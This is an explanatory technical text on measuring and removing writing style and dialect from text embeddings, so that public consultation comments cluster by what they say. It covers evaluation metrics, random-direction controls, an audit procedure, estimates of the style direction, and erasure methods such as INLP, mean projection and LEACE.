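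Spelling and grammar errors appear to matter less, at least for summaries. In *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) used eight language models to produce over 106,000 summaries of 182 public comments on two US environmental regulations, across various conditions. In one experiment, they added misspellings, missing articles, wrong verb forms and similar errors to the less well-written comments, at a rate of 2 to 2.5 per 100 words. They found evidence that the errors did not affect the summaries' sentiment, reading level or similarity to the original comment. The effect on length was statistically significant, but a Bayesian analysis of it was inconclusive.

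A stated occupation did affect the summaries. When the same comment came from a "street vendor" instead of a "financial analyst", its summary was about 1% less similar to the original and 0.7 school grades simpler. Removing style from the wording wouldn't remove this difference, because the comment's wording was the same in both cases.

Embeddings may still register fluency despite the result on errors. Kim and colleagues tested summaries of comments at least 50 words long, and added errors at about half the rate that earlier research has documented among native speakers. When Yang randomly replaced 5% of characters, which would affect nearly a quarter of five-letter words, the embeddings of short tweets moved noticeably. The effect of errors also can't be used to estimate the effect of dialect. In Yang's reasoning tests, dialect did more harm than random noise. *Lost in the Request* (2026),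 a study of AI agents that handle email, found that dialect lowered performance on all three of its benchmarks, though each request contained as many dialect features as possible.

### Measures of style and substance

Testing a removal method requires at least one measure of how much style remains and one of how much substance is preserved. Five measures cover most needs.

**Probe AUC** measures residual style, the style information a classifier can still recover after a removal step. The analyst trains a new probe on the altered embeddings, since the old probe's weights may no longer suit them, and tests it on unseen comments. AUC is safer than accuracy when one style dominates. If 90% of comments are in standard English, a constant guess is 90% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5. Both halves of a matched pair should go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise a flexible probe can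 memorise what one half is about and give its partner the same, wrong style label, which makes the removal look more successful than it was. Even if a linear probe has an AUC of 0.5, a nonlinear one might still detect style.

**Purity** needs substance labels, which people assign by reading a sample of comments. If nⱼₗ is the number of comments in cluster j with label l, and N is the total, then

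purity = (1/N) Σⱼ maxₗ nⱼₗ

Purity tends to rise with the number of clusters and reaches 1 when every comment has its own cluster, so it is only useful for comparing results with the same number of clusters.

**The adjusted Rand index** looks at pairs of comments and corrects for chance. Let C be the number of pairs that share a cluster, L the number that share a label, B the number that share both, and T the number of all possible pairs. Then

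ARI = (B − CL/T) / ((C + L)/2 − CL/T)

The term CL/T is the overlap expected from random grouping. The index is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for random clusters, so large groups don't inflate it the way they inflate purity.

**Recall at k** is the share of the other comments with the same label that appear among a comment's k nearest neighbours, averaged over all comments. If more than k other comments share the label, the analyst divides by k instead of by their number, so that the best possible score is still 1. Because recall at k doesn't depend on a clustering algorithm, it can show whether a poor result comes from the embeddings or from k-means.

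**The share of matched pairs in the same cluster** is the closest measure of the original problem, that people who agree end up in different clusters. It needs no substance labels. A high score is easy to get if this is the only measure, because a method that puts every comment into one cluster scores 100%.

The four invented bus lane comments from earlier, with coordinates for stance and style, show how the measures behave. Deleting the style coordinate changes them as follows, if the two supporters count as one matched pair and the two opponents as another:

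| Measure | With style | Without style |
|---|---|---|
| Probe AUC for style | 1 | 0.5 |
| Purity by stance | 0.5 | 1 |
| Adjusted Rand index by stance | −0.5 | 1 |
| Recall at 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Matched pairs in the same cluster | 0% | 100% |

Methods rarely improve every metric at once. If a method lowers both probe AUC and recall at k, it has probably removed substance along with style.

### Controls

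A removal method changes the embeddings, and almost any change will alter some clusters. The simplest control is to remove a random direction instead. If v is a direction of length 1, removing it turns an embedding e into

e′ = e − (e · v)v

The analyst repeats this with many random directions and checks whether removing the style direction helps more than removing nearly any of the random ones. If a method removes ten directions, the control should remove ten random directions.

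Removing a random direction is an easy control to beat. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1/768 of an embedding's squared length, or about 0.13%, so removing it changes almost nothing. A style direction may account for far more, so removing it could improve the clusters just because it removes a large source of variation, and removing another large source might work equally well. A stricter control draws random combinations of the leading principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most, and keeps those that remove about as much variation as the style direction.

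One style-removal method may retain more substance than another only because it changed the embeddings less. The analyst can therefore run each method at several strengths, for instance by subtracting half of the style component instead of all of it, and compare the methods at settings that move the embeddings equally far.

The average change in cosine similarity over all pairs of comments is a better measure for this purpose than movement in coordinates, which can be misleading. Retraining a model can rotate the whole space, which changes every text's coordinates but leaves every distance, and therefore every cluster, the same. For a fine-tuned model, it also makes sense to check whether the ranking of each comment's neighbours has changed, because training can raise all similarities together without changing which comments are closest.

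### An audit for a consultation team

A team can test its own pipeline before deciding whether to remove style. The test mainly takes people's time, because someone has to write and check the rewrites.

1. Draw about 200 comments at random, with extra ones from any small group whose dialect or fluency is a concern, and have two people label what each comment claims.
2. Write three new versions of each comment. One keeps the claim but changes the style, another keeps both claim and style but changes the words, and the last keeps the style but reverses the stance. Where possible, start from real dialect comments and rewrite them in standard English, because invented dialect may be too mild or simply wrong. A speaker of the dialect should check the pairs.
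3. Embed everything with the model and settings that the consultation will use, including any reduction to fewer dimensions.
4. Compare how far each kind of rewrite moves a comment. The yardstick should be the typical distance between different claims in this consultation, not the distance between unrelated texts.
5. Cluster the full set of original comments. Then replace a random half of the sampled comments with their restyled versions, cluster again, and see how many comments change groups. Do the same with the reworded versions.
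6. Place each rewrite in the nearest original cluster and count how many end up with the comment they came from.
7. Repeat the clustering from several random starting points with no rewrites at all, to see how many comments change groups by chance.

The reworded comments provide a baseline, because any rewrite moves an embedding a little. If 90% of them stay in the same cluster as the original but only 75% of the restyled ones do, the difference of 15 percentage points is a reasonable estimate of the effect of style. With 200 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 7 points, so a difference of 3 points would be weak evidence. The reversed comments test whether the clusters separate supporters from opponents. If most of them stay in the same cluster as the originals, the clusters don't, and removing style may not be enough to fix that.

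The team has little reason to alter the embeddings if restyled comments stay in the same cluster as their originals as often as reworded ones do, and if replacing half the sample barely changes the clusters. This is true even if a probe can identify dialect perfectly. If style does split comments, the team should set aside half of the matched pairs before trying a remedy. A method that learns from a set of pairs will usually bring those pairs together, so the team needs the pairs set aside to test whether it works on other people's comments.

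## Finding the style direction

To remove style by linear projection, an analyst first estimates the style direction from examples. These can be matched pairs or separate texts labeled, for example, "formal" and "informal". If the formal examples also differ from the informal ones in subject or opinion, the estimated direction will include some of that difference, and removing the direction will also remove information about subject or opinion.

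### Where style labels come from

People can supply the labels directly. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (Erk and Apidianaki, 2024) used existing human ratings of how formal words are, and kept the 1,274 words on which the raters agreed most. A consultation team could have people rate a few hundred comments and train a classifier on the ratings to score the rest. Raters may mark dialect as informal, though, and the classifier would learn the same mistake. Using metadata takes less work, since a team may already know whether each comment arrived as a letter or through a web form. But if organisations send most of the letters, that label also reflects what organisations want.

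Labelling millions of messages for dialect by hand would be impractical, so Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, inferred the labels from location and vocabulary. They collected 59.2 million US tweets from 2013 with coordinates, and matched each to a census area of typically 600 to 3,000 people. This gave each of the 2.8 million authors an average racial make-up for the places they tweeted from. A statistical model then learned four word distributions, one each for the white, Black, Hispanic and Asian census categories, and estimated how much of every tweet came from each. For a tweet of N words, of which the model assigns Nₖ to category k, the estimated share of that category is

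(Nₖ + 10πₖ) / (N + 10)

where πₖ is the category's share of the population in the author's areas. Location therefore counts as much as ten words. The tweets that the researchers sampled averaged 9.4 words, so where someone tweets from has about as much weight in this formula as what they write. Distinctive words can still outweigh location, because they strongly affect Nₖ. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), which uses the same corpus, notes that a tweet can get a high African American score for either reason.

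The labels track dialect. Of 31 spellings that reflect African American pronunciation, 30 were at least as common in the African American word distribution as in the others, and 13 were at least 100 times as common. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as frequent in tweets by authors the model aligned with African American language as in tweets by white-aligned authors.

But the model counts any word that one group uses more, so the name of a local church or sports team can raise a score just as grammar does. An early version had only two categories, African American and everything else, and it put Spanish words in the African American one. The researchers added categories to fix this, and the Spanish words moved to the Asian category, which seems to have worked partly as a catch-all. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used the labels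 as a stand-in for race and warned that they correlate highly with the language of the tweets.

A direction fitted to such labels may therefore capture topic as well as style. This is a particular risk in a local consultation, because people who live near each other use the same buses. If most residents of one district write in African American English and complain about the number 14 bus, the direction will partly measure whether a comment is about that bus.

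### Style embeddings still contain topic

A style embedding model is designed to give similar lists of numbers to texts in similar styles, whatever their subject. An analyst could use one to group comments by style, then use the groups as labels. Many of these models are trained to place texts by the same author closer together and texts by different authors further apart, on the assumption that people write consistently. But people also tend to write about the same subjects repeatedly, so the model may group texts by subject as well as style.

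Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, tried to stop a model from identifying authors by topic instead of style. They used posts from Reddit, a site divided into forums by subject. Two posts by the same author came from the same forum 56% of the time, against about 1% for randomly chosen posts by different authors, so a model could identify many authors by topic alone. The researchers trained on 210,000 sets of three posts, each containing an original post, another by the same author, and one by a different author. They took the different author's post from the same conversation as the original, so that a shared topic no longer pointed to the right author. They also trained versions with that post drawn from the same forum or at random.

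The test makes the model choose between matching style and matching content. For example, the model gets an informal sentence and has to pick the closer of two others. One is an informal sentence on a different topic, and the other is a formal paraphrase of the original. The correct answer is the informal sentence, because it has the same style.

| Model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Language model before style training | 5% |
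| Different author chosen at random | 24% |
| Different author from the same forum | 32% |
| Different author from the same conversation | 42% |
| Guessing | 50% |

Controlling for topic helped a lot, but even the best model matched texts by content rather than style more than half the time. The test is hard because a paraphrase usually shares many words with the original. The best version was right 69% of the time on formality but 4% of the time on contractions such as "don't". Using conversations to control for topic also leaves some clues to content. As Wegmann and colleagues point out, someone who writes "my husband" is probably not the person who writes "my wife" in the same thread.

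Clustering posts with the best model produced groups that followed habits such as omitting the final full stop, writing "i" for "I", and using curly or straight apostrophes. These patterns were the easiest to spot by eye, so the model may have captured subtler ones too. Still, the shape of an apostrophe often depends on the writer's device, and removing that difference from consultation responses would do little for people who write in dialect.

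Progress since then has been modest. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on 96 datasets, some of which pose similar choices between style and content. On content independence, StyleDistance, a model trained on synthetic rewrites, scored 44 out of 100. The 2022 conversation model scored 32, and LUAR, a model trained on authorship without that control, scored about 11. StyleDistance's training data included two of the eleven datasets behind this score, and without the overlapping data, its lead over the 2022 model shrank to about 2 points. An analyst who takes labels from any of these models should check whether the labels also predict topic or stance.

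### Three estimates of the direction

Suppose an analyst has labelled comments as formal or informal. Let μ_F be the average embedding of the formal comments and μ_I the average embedding of the informal ones. The simplest estimate of the style direction is the difference between the means:

d = μ_F − μ_I

Another is the weight vector w of a linear classifier, which labels a comment e as formal when w · e exceeds some threshold. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix V, which records how the coordinates vary together within a group, the best weights are

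w = V⁻¹(μ_F − μ_I)

or any positive multiple of that. With n matched pairs, where fᵢ is the formal version of comment i and gᵢ the informal one, the analyst can instead average the differences within pairs:

δ = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − gᵢ)

The classifier's weights, w, and the difference between means, d, can point in quite different directions when coordinates are correlated. Suppose formal comments score 1 higher on average than informal ones on the first of two coordinates and the same on the second, so d = (1, 0). Within each group, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Then w is proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39° away from d.

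The second coordinate gets a large weight even though the groups don't differ on it. Suppose it measures comment length, and longer comments also tend to score higher on the first coordinate. Subtracting some of the length then makes it easier to tell whether a high first score is due to formality. This improves prediction, but w is a poor direction to remove. Projecting it out leaves the two group averages 0.62 apart, compared with 1 at the start, while projecting out d makes them equal.

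The factor V⁻¹ is also why a probe can put large weights on coordinates that barely vary. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that when probes are fitted by ordinary least squares, with no penalty on large weights, their weights concentrate in low-variance noise. A penalty can help, but the paper doesn't claim that it will recover the right direction.

The estimates can point in very different directions. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), an analysis of language models' internal states, the average absolute cosine similarity between the difference of means and a logistic classifier's weights was 0.07, so the two were almost at right angles, yet both separated the classes cleanly. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that differences of means classified true and false statements about as accurately as logistic regression, and identified directions with more causal influence on what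 the model wrote. Neither experiment used text embeddings, but the algebra is the same, and the difference of means looks like the better choice for removal.

Its weakness is that it includes any difference in what the two groups say. If each embedding is roughly the sum of a style part and a substance part, then

d = style difference + (average substance of formal comments − average substance of informal comments)

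Take the four bus lane comments again, with stance at ±1 and style at ±2, but suppose that three-quarters of formal writers support the lane and only a quarter of informal writers do. The average stance is 0.5 among formal writers and −0.5 among informal ones, so d = (1, 4) instead of (0, 4). Removing that direction leaves each comment with a single number:

| Comment | Position after removing d |
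|---|---|
| Informal supporter | 1.46 |
| Formal supporter | 0.49 |
| Informal opponent | −0.49 |
| Formal opponent | −1.46 |

The formal supporter is now exactly as far from the informal opponent as from the other supporter.

Matched pairs avoid this because both comments in a pair have the same substance, which cancels when one embedding is subtracted from the other. A formal supporter's comment and its informal rewrite both support the lane, so stance and topic cancel. This works even if nearly all formal writers are supporters. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models' internal states, where subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share.

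Anything the rewriter changes consistently will stay in the average, including dropped hedges or a language model's own habits. Rewriting in both directions and using more than one rewriter is safer.

The number of pairs also matters. If half of the average squared distance within Yang's dialect pairs came from a shift common to all pairs and half from differences specific to each pair, an average over five pairs would typically point about 24° away from the true shift. With 100 pairs the error would be about 6°, so an audit that sets aside half of its 200 pairs for testing should still have enough.

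### Formality scores and several dialects

Formality is a matter of degree, and sorting comments into two boxes throws away information. If yᵢ is the formality score of comment i, with average ȳ, and ē is the average embedding, the analyst can calculate

d = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(eᵢ − ē)

Comments with extreme scores count the most. If there are only two possible scores, the resulting direction is the same as that of the difference between means. It has the same weakness, because it also picks up any opinion that correlates with formality.

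Erk and Apidianaki took another approach with single words. They fitted a direction f so that each word's position along it matched its human rating, by minimising

Σ (eᵢ · f − c yᵢ − b)²

where eᵢ is now a word's embedding, and c and b convert ratings to positions. They then added a penalty for departing from directions given by pairs of contrasting words. Combining ratings with pairs predicted human ratings markedly better than pairs alone, especially where the pairs worked badly. Their five formality pairs show why pairs can fail. "Highest" and "paramount" are fairly close in meaning, but "winner" and "recipient" are not, since someone can receive a prize without beating anyone. For removal, the fitted direction has the same drawback as a classifier, because the fit also adjusts for correlations between coordinates.

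Several dialects usually need more than one direction. With C language varieties, the analyst can choose one as a reference and calculate the difference between it and each of the others, which gives up to C − 1 directions. Standard English and the five dialects that Yang tested with Multi-VALUE would give up to five. Pooling the dialects under the label "non-standard" is risky. If one dialect moves embeddings by 1 along some coordinate and another moves them by −1, the pooled difference on that coordinate can be zero even though both groups' embeddings have moved away from everyone else's.

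### Looking for the direction without labels

Labels and matched pairs take work, so it would be convenient to find the unwanted direction from the embeddings alone. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, tested this on six collections of documents with ten embedding models. The unwanted attribute was always the language or the source of a document. They compared three substitutes for labels:

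- **Principal components.** Remove the direction along which the embeddings vary most, or several such directions.
- **K-means.** Cluster the embeddings, choose the number of clusters that gives the best silhouette score, and treat the clusters as if they were labels.
- **Sparse autoencoder.** Train a small neural network to rebuild each embedding from a few of many learned directions. Then select the 32 directions whose use is most closely associated with the k-means clusters.

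For the last two, the researchers passed the result to LEACE, a linear erasure method that removes the information a linear classifier could use to predict a label. They estimated every change on one part of each collection and tested it on the rest. The table shows their results with E5-small, a multilingual embedding model. For the first four collections, the score is recall at 10, here the share of searches in which a document's counterpart was among its ten nearest neighbours. A counterpart is, for example, the same court decision in another language. For the US policy documents, the score is the topic purity of 21 clusters.

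| Collection (unwanted attribute) | Original | One component removed | K-means | Sparse autoencoder | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (4 languages) | 0.597 | 0.811 | 0.814 | 0.811 | 0.877 |
| Swiss court decisions (3 languages) | 0.492 | 0.897 | 0.969 | 0.916 | 0.969 |
| Swiss laws (3 languages) | 0.784 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.981 |
| US Supreme Court summaries (3 sources) | 0.626 | 0.721 | 0.787 | 0.770 | 0.800 |
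| US policy documents (3 sources) | 0.242 | 0.318 | 0.320 | 0.263 | 0.352 |

The sixth collection, of congressional bills and tweets, had no measure of meaning. Using k-means there lowered a linear probe's AUC for identifying the source from 1.000 to 0.612, compared with 0.609 using the true labels.

On the Swiss court decisions, the k-means clusters worked exactly as well as the true language labels because they closely matched the three languages. This was a very favourable case because every decision appeared once in each language, so language was unrelated to content, as in a set of matched pairs. German and French also differ far more than two registers of English do.

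The Supreme Court summaries, which came from Wikipedia and the legal sites Oyez and LexisNexis, were harder. With E5-small, the k-means clusters matched the sources fairly well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.74. With MiniLM, another small model, the index was 0.08. Using the MiniLM clusters as labels for style removal lowered the probe's AUC only from 0.986 to 0.950, while using the true labels lowered it to 0.611. Removing the first principal component instead left the AUC at 0.986. MiniLM's embeddings contained the source, but they varied more in other directions.

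This was not unique to MiniLM. Kiepura and colleagues compared all ten models on only the summaries from Oyez and LexisNexis. The clusters matched the source well for just the three E5 models, with indices from 0.64 to 0.88. For the other seven, the index was 0.01 or lower.

K-means could go wrong more seriously in a consultation, such as one about a bus lane, because it would group the comments by whatever separates them most. If that is style, the clusters can serve as style labels and removing the difference between them should help, but if it is stance, the same procedure will remove the residents' opinions. The study didn't examine cases where the unwanted attribute and the substance were correlated.

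Removing more directions helped only up to a point. On the Swiss court decisions, removing a second principal component raised recall from 0.897 to 0.968 and cut the linear probe's AUC from 0.906 to 0.634, as one would expect with three languages. Removing 22 or 23 components lowered the AUC slightly further, to 0.600, but recall fell to 0.882. On the policy documents, removing 20 or 21 components gave a topic purity of 0.215, worse than leaving the embeddings unchanged. Broad changes also slightly reduced performance on unrelated legal search tasks.

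None of this fully hid the unwanted attribute. After erasure with true labels, a linear probe's AUC for the language of a Swiss court decision was 0.577, but a neural network still reached 0.923. For the Supreme Court summaries, the figures were 0.615 and 0.880. Recall still improved greatly, so nonlinear traces don't necessarily keep similar documents apart. A team that wants better clusters can tolerate more of these traces than one that wants to conceal who wrote a comment.

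Kiepura and colleagues say that whether their findings extend to writing style remains unexplored. Style may be harder to isolate than language. In Yang's tests, dialect moved embeddings less than translation did, so texts in dialect are less likely to form clusters as clean as those of the Swiss languages. Kiepura and colleagues also needed the true labels to tell where their substitutes for those labels had worked, and they leave open how to choose a method without them. A consultation team using substitutes would therefore still need some style labels or matched pairs to check that a direction represents style before removing it.

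## Removing a style direction by linear projection

After estimating a style direction, an analyst can remove it from each embedding with a single subtraction. Methods differ mainly in which direction they subtract and how they measure the amount of style in each comment. Most of the evidence for these methods concerns gender in word vectors or the source and language of documents, so an analyst must partly infer their effect on writing style in a consultation.

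### Subtracting one direction

Let x be a comment's embedding and u a style direction of length 1. The dot product x · u is the amount of x that lies along u. The analyst wants the closest vector to x that has none of it. Split x into two parts:

x = (x · u)u + r

The remainder r has no component along u, because r · u = x · u − (x · u)(u · u), and u · u = 1. Now take any vector v that also has no component along u. The difference x − v consists of (x · u)u and r − v, which lie at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem

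‖x − v‖² = (x · u)² + ‖r − v‖²

This is smallest when v = r. The closest style-free replacement for x is therefore

x′ = x − (x · u)u

which mathematicians call an orthogonal projection. For two comments x and y, the squared distance after projection is

‖x′ − y′‖² = ‖x − y‖² − ((x − y) · u)²

Projection therefore never pushes two comments apart, and comments with the same amount of style stay exactly as far apart as before.

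Another limit is that projecting out the shift shared by all matched pairs leaves most of the difference specific to each pair. Yang's dialect pairs were a squared distance of 0.16 apart. If half of that came from the shared shift, removing it would leave about 0.08, close to the squared distance of 0.10 between two different complaints with a similarity of 0.95.

With several dialects, the analyst has several directions to remove. If they are not perpendicular, subtracting them one after another puts back some of the earlier ones. The analyst should first convert them into perpendicular directions that span the same space, then subtract each embedding's component along every one.

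### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed finding the directions by training classifiers. Their method is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. A classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors for which its weighted sum of the coordinates is zero, and INLP repeatedly moves the embeddings into such a space:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the style label from the embeddings, and keep its weight vector w.
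2. Scale w to length 1 and subtract every embedding's component along it. The classifier now gives every comment the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered embeddings and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

One round is rarely enough, because a classifier's weights point in the direction that best predicts the label, and other directions may also predict it. In the earlier example with two correlated coordinates, formal comments average 1 higher than informal ones on the first coordinate and the same on the second, which measures length. If half the comments are formal, the best linear classifier labels 80% of them correctly. Removing that classifier's direction leaves the group averages 0.62 apart, so a new classifier is still right 59% of the time. A second round removes the only direction left,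 which erases both coordinates, even though formal and informal comments had the same average length from the start.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proved that INLP generally risks removing more dimensions than necessary. For linear regression, it is enough to remove the one direction given by the covariance between the embeddings and the label. When there are two labels, this direction lies along the difference between the group averages. INLP starts with the regression's weights, which usually point in a different direction, so it can remove more than one dimension.

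The 2020 experiments tested INLP on gender in word vectors, which are embeddings of single words. From the 150,000 most common words, the researchers selected the 7,500 most male-biased, the 7,500 most female-biased, and 7,500 neutral words, measuring bias along the line from "she" to "he". At first, a linear classifier could separate the male-biased from the female-biased words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%.

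Choosing directions by hand worked much less well. Ten rounds of INLP cut the classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, but removing ten directions defined by word pairs such as "woman" and "man" left it at 80.7%. A consultation team that defined formality with a few word pairs would probably miss much of it.

A small neural network, which can combine coordinates in nonlinear ways, still identified a word's gender bias with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds of INLP.

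### Mean projection

If a linear classifier depends on the difference between group averages, the analyst can remove that difference directly. Mean projection scales the difference, μ_F − μ_I, to length 1 and subtracts each comment's component along it, which makes the two averages equal.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared mean projection with INLP on the same gender task. With two classes of words, one mean projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach the same level. A neural network's accuracy was 81.6% after mean projection, slightly lower than after INLP.

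Mean projection also disturbed the other relationships between words much less than INLP did. Across the three nearest neighbours of each of 40 randomly chosen words, mean projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours and INLP changed 43.

INLP's one apparent advantage was that it raised the correlation between word similarities and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489 on a standard test, which suggested that gender had been distorting the similarities. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues got nearly the same correlation, 0.478 on average, by following one mean projection with 34 random ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from having fewer dimensions, not from removing gender. The random-direction control guards against mistaking the effect of having fewer dimensions for the effect of removing the target direction.

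Mean projection is sensitive to outliers. Suppose nine formal comments score 1 on some coordinate, a tenth scores −9, and ten informal comments all score 0. Both averages are 0, so mean projection changes nothing, even though a cutoff at 0.5 still labels 19 of the 20 comments correctly as formal or informal. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose using a kind of multidimensional median instead, but computing it exactly in hundreds of dimensions would take too long. A team would do better to check for odd comments first, such as a petition pasted into the form.

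### LEACE

Many transformations can make the group averages equal, and some change the embeddings more than others. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found the one that changes them least. LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. It chooses the transformation r, consisting of a matrix multiplication and a constant shift, that minimises

average ‖r(x) − x‖²

subject to

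Cov(r(x), z) = 0

where z is the style label. The constraint means that no coordinate of the new embeddings rises or falls with the label on average. When there are two labels, this is the same as requiring equal group averages.

The solution has a closed form, so the analyst can calculate it directly without training anything:

r(x) = x − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding, and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the embeddings, formal and informal together. From right to left, the formula first subtracts the average from x and multiplies by Σ^−½. This step, called whitening, rescales the space so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. P then picks out the part of the whitened embedding that lies along the covariance with the label. Multiplying by Σ^½ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

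With two labels, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [w · (x − μ) / (w · d)] d

where d = μ_F − μ_I and w = Σ⁻¹d, which points the same way as the weights of the best linear classifier in the earlier example. LEACE thus uses the classifier's weights to judge how formal a comment is, then subtracts that much of the difference between averages. INLP uses w for both jobs in each round, and mean projection uses d for both.

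In the example with two coordinates, write a comment's embedding as (a, b), measured from the overall average. The methods change it as follows:

| Method | New embedding | Average squared change | Gap left between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (0.39a + 0.49b, 0.49a + 0.61b) | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 2.25 | 0 |
| Mean projection | (0, b) | 1.25 | 0 |
| LEACE | (0.8b, b) | 0.61 | 0 |

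Mean projection discards the first coordinate completely. LEACE keeps the part that length can predict, because that part is unrelated to formality, and so makes a change about half as large.

The smallest change to the embeddings isn't necessarily the best one for clustering. In the example, LEACE leaves two copies of length, so two comments that differ by 1 in length alone end up 1.28 apart instead of 1. Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can push comments apart. This might help if the second coordinate measured stance, but if it measured length, the clusters would depend more on length than before. Since both methods take little compute, a team can try each and compare the clusters.

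Whitening also needs a good estimate of Σ, which is hard to get from 200 comments in 768 dimensions. But estimating Σ requires no style labels, so a team can use every comment in the consultation for Σ and the labelled sample only for d. The averages of the labelled groups will still match exactly, because the formula makes them equal for any w where w · d isn't zero.

### What linear guardedness guarantees

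LEACE achieves linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier predicts the label with a lower average loss than a constant guess. The loss is a convex penalty for wrong scores, such as the one logistic regression minimises.

If the two groups have the same average embedding, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average convex penalty than giving every comment the same score. A linear classifier gives comment x the score w · x + b, so groups with the same average embedding also have the same average score, s. For a convex penalty, the average penalty over a group is never lower than the penalty at the group's average score, so giving every comment the score s does at least as well as the classifier. The converse also holds, because if the average embeddings differ, some linear classifier can use the difference.

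The guarantee covers loss but not accuracy. In the outlier example, a cutoff labelled 95% of comments correctly even though the averages were equal. Logistic regression would not find that cutoff, because the one formal comment at −9 would incur a huge penalty. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of image embeddings, notes that some linear scores can still rank one group above the other when the averages are equal.

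The guarantee also does not automatically extend to new comments. He and colleagues show that when the style signal is strong, the squared difference remaining between averages on new data grows in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of labelled examples. With 768 dimensions, this ratio is 0.38 for 2,000 labelled comments and 3.8 for 200. This matters less to a team that has labels for every comment, because it can fit the eraser on the same comments it will cluster. A team that labels only a sample relies on the sample's averages being close to those of all the comments.

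A study also has to test the eraser on comments that were not used to fit it. On the comments that were used, LEACE guarantees that a newly fitted logistic probe will have an AUC of exactly 0.5, so that score is not evidence that the eraser works on other comments.

Style can also remain detectable within a subgroup. Suppose half the residents support a bus lane, and formal supporters score 1 higher on some coordinate than informal supporters, but formal opponents score 1 lower than informal opponents. If style and stance are unrelated, the differences cancel in the full collection, so no linear classifier can use them. But an analyst who divides the supporters' cluster into smaller themes could end up sorting the supporters by formality. He and colleagues found a similar problem in chest X-rays, where classifiers could still detect after LEACE whether a patient had a chest tube among patients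 with the same diagnosis.

If every comment has a style label, a simpler method is to subtract each group's average from its members. This makes the averages equal and leaves all distances within each group unchanged. EleutherAI, a research group involved in developing LEACE, warns that erasure based on each text's true label can increase the information available to nonlinear classifiers. For example, suppose a coordinate contains only whole numbers, and the group averages are 2.5 and 4. After subtraction, every value in the first group ends in .5 and every value in the second is a whole number, so a nonlinear classifier can separate the groups perfectly. This difference would barely affect k-means, so the warning applies more to privacy than to clustering.

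### Erasing the source or language of a document

The strongest evidence that erasure improves clusters comes from Fan and colleagues, who used LEACE to erase either the source or the language of documents from the embeddings of ten models. They then checked whether documents with the same content were closer together.

Their clustering test used summaries of congressional bills, executive orders and newspaper articles, which human coders had sorted into 21 policy areas. They ran k-means with 21 clusters before and after erasing information about the source from the embeddings. Erasure raised both purity and the adjusted Rand index for every model, whether they clustered all three sources together or any two of them. With all three, purity rose by 0.09 to 0.16.

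The researchers also tested retrieval by measuring recall at 1 on summaries of the same court case from different sources or in different languages. The table shows some of the results:

| Documents and erased attribute | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills, orders and news (source) | MiniLM | Purity | 0.269 | 0.411 |
| Bills, orders and news (source) | MiniLM | Adjusted Rand index | 0.096 | 0.205 |
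| Bills, orders and news (source) | GIST-small | Purity | 0.330 | 0.483 |
| Swiss cases in German and French (language) | E5-base | Recall at 1 | 0.178 | 0.748 |
| Swiss cases in German and French (language) | Nomic-v2 | Recall at 1 | 0.596 | 0.767 |
| Swiss cases in German and French (language) | MiniLM | Recall at 1 | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| US cases from LexisNexis and Wikipedia (source) | E5-base | Recall at 1 | 0.188 | 0.341 |

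These are large improvements for a method that takes so little compute, but the clusters were still far from the human categories. Even with GIST-small, which had the highest purity of any model on the three sources, more than half the documents were outside the majority category of their cluster after erasure. Some gains were also tiny, such as when the researchers clustered orders and news alone and purity for E5-small rose from 0.289 to 0.290.

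The German and French results show that erasure can't add meaning that the embedding model failed to capture. E5-base is multilingual, so it had apparently placed German and French versions of a case in similar positions within each language's region of the space. Removing the difference between the regions brought them together. MiniLM isn't multilingual, and its recall stayed close to zero. Similarly, removing the dialect direction won't help if the model doesn't capture the meaning of a dialect word.

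Erasure helped most when the unwanted attribute dominated the embeddings. Fan and colleagues measured the share of variation in each retrieval dataset that lay along the first principal component. That share had a correlation of 0.79 with the percentage improvement in recall at 1. Some of the correlation may arise because percentage improvements are easier to achieve from a low starting score. Still, the pattern makes sense, because removing an attribute that barely affects distances can't help much.

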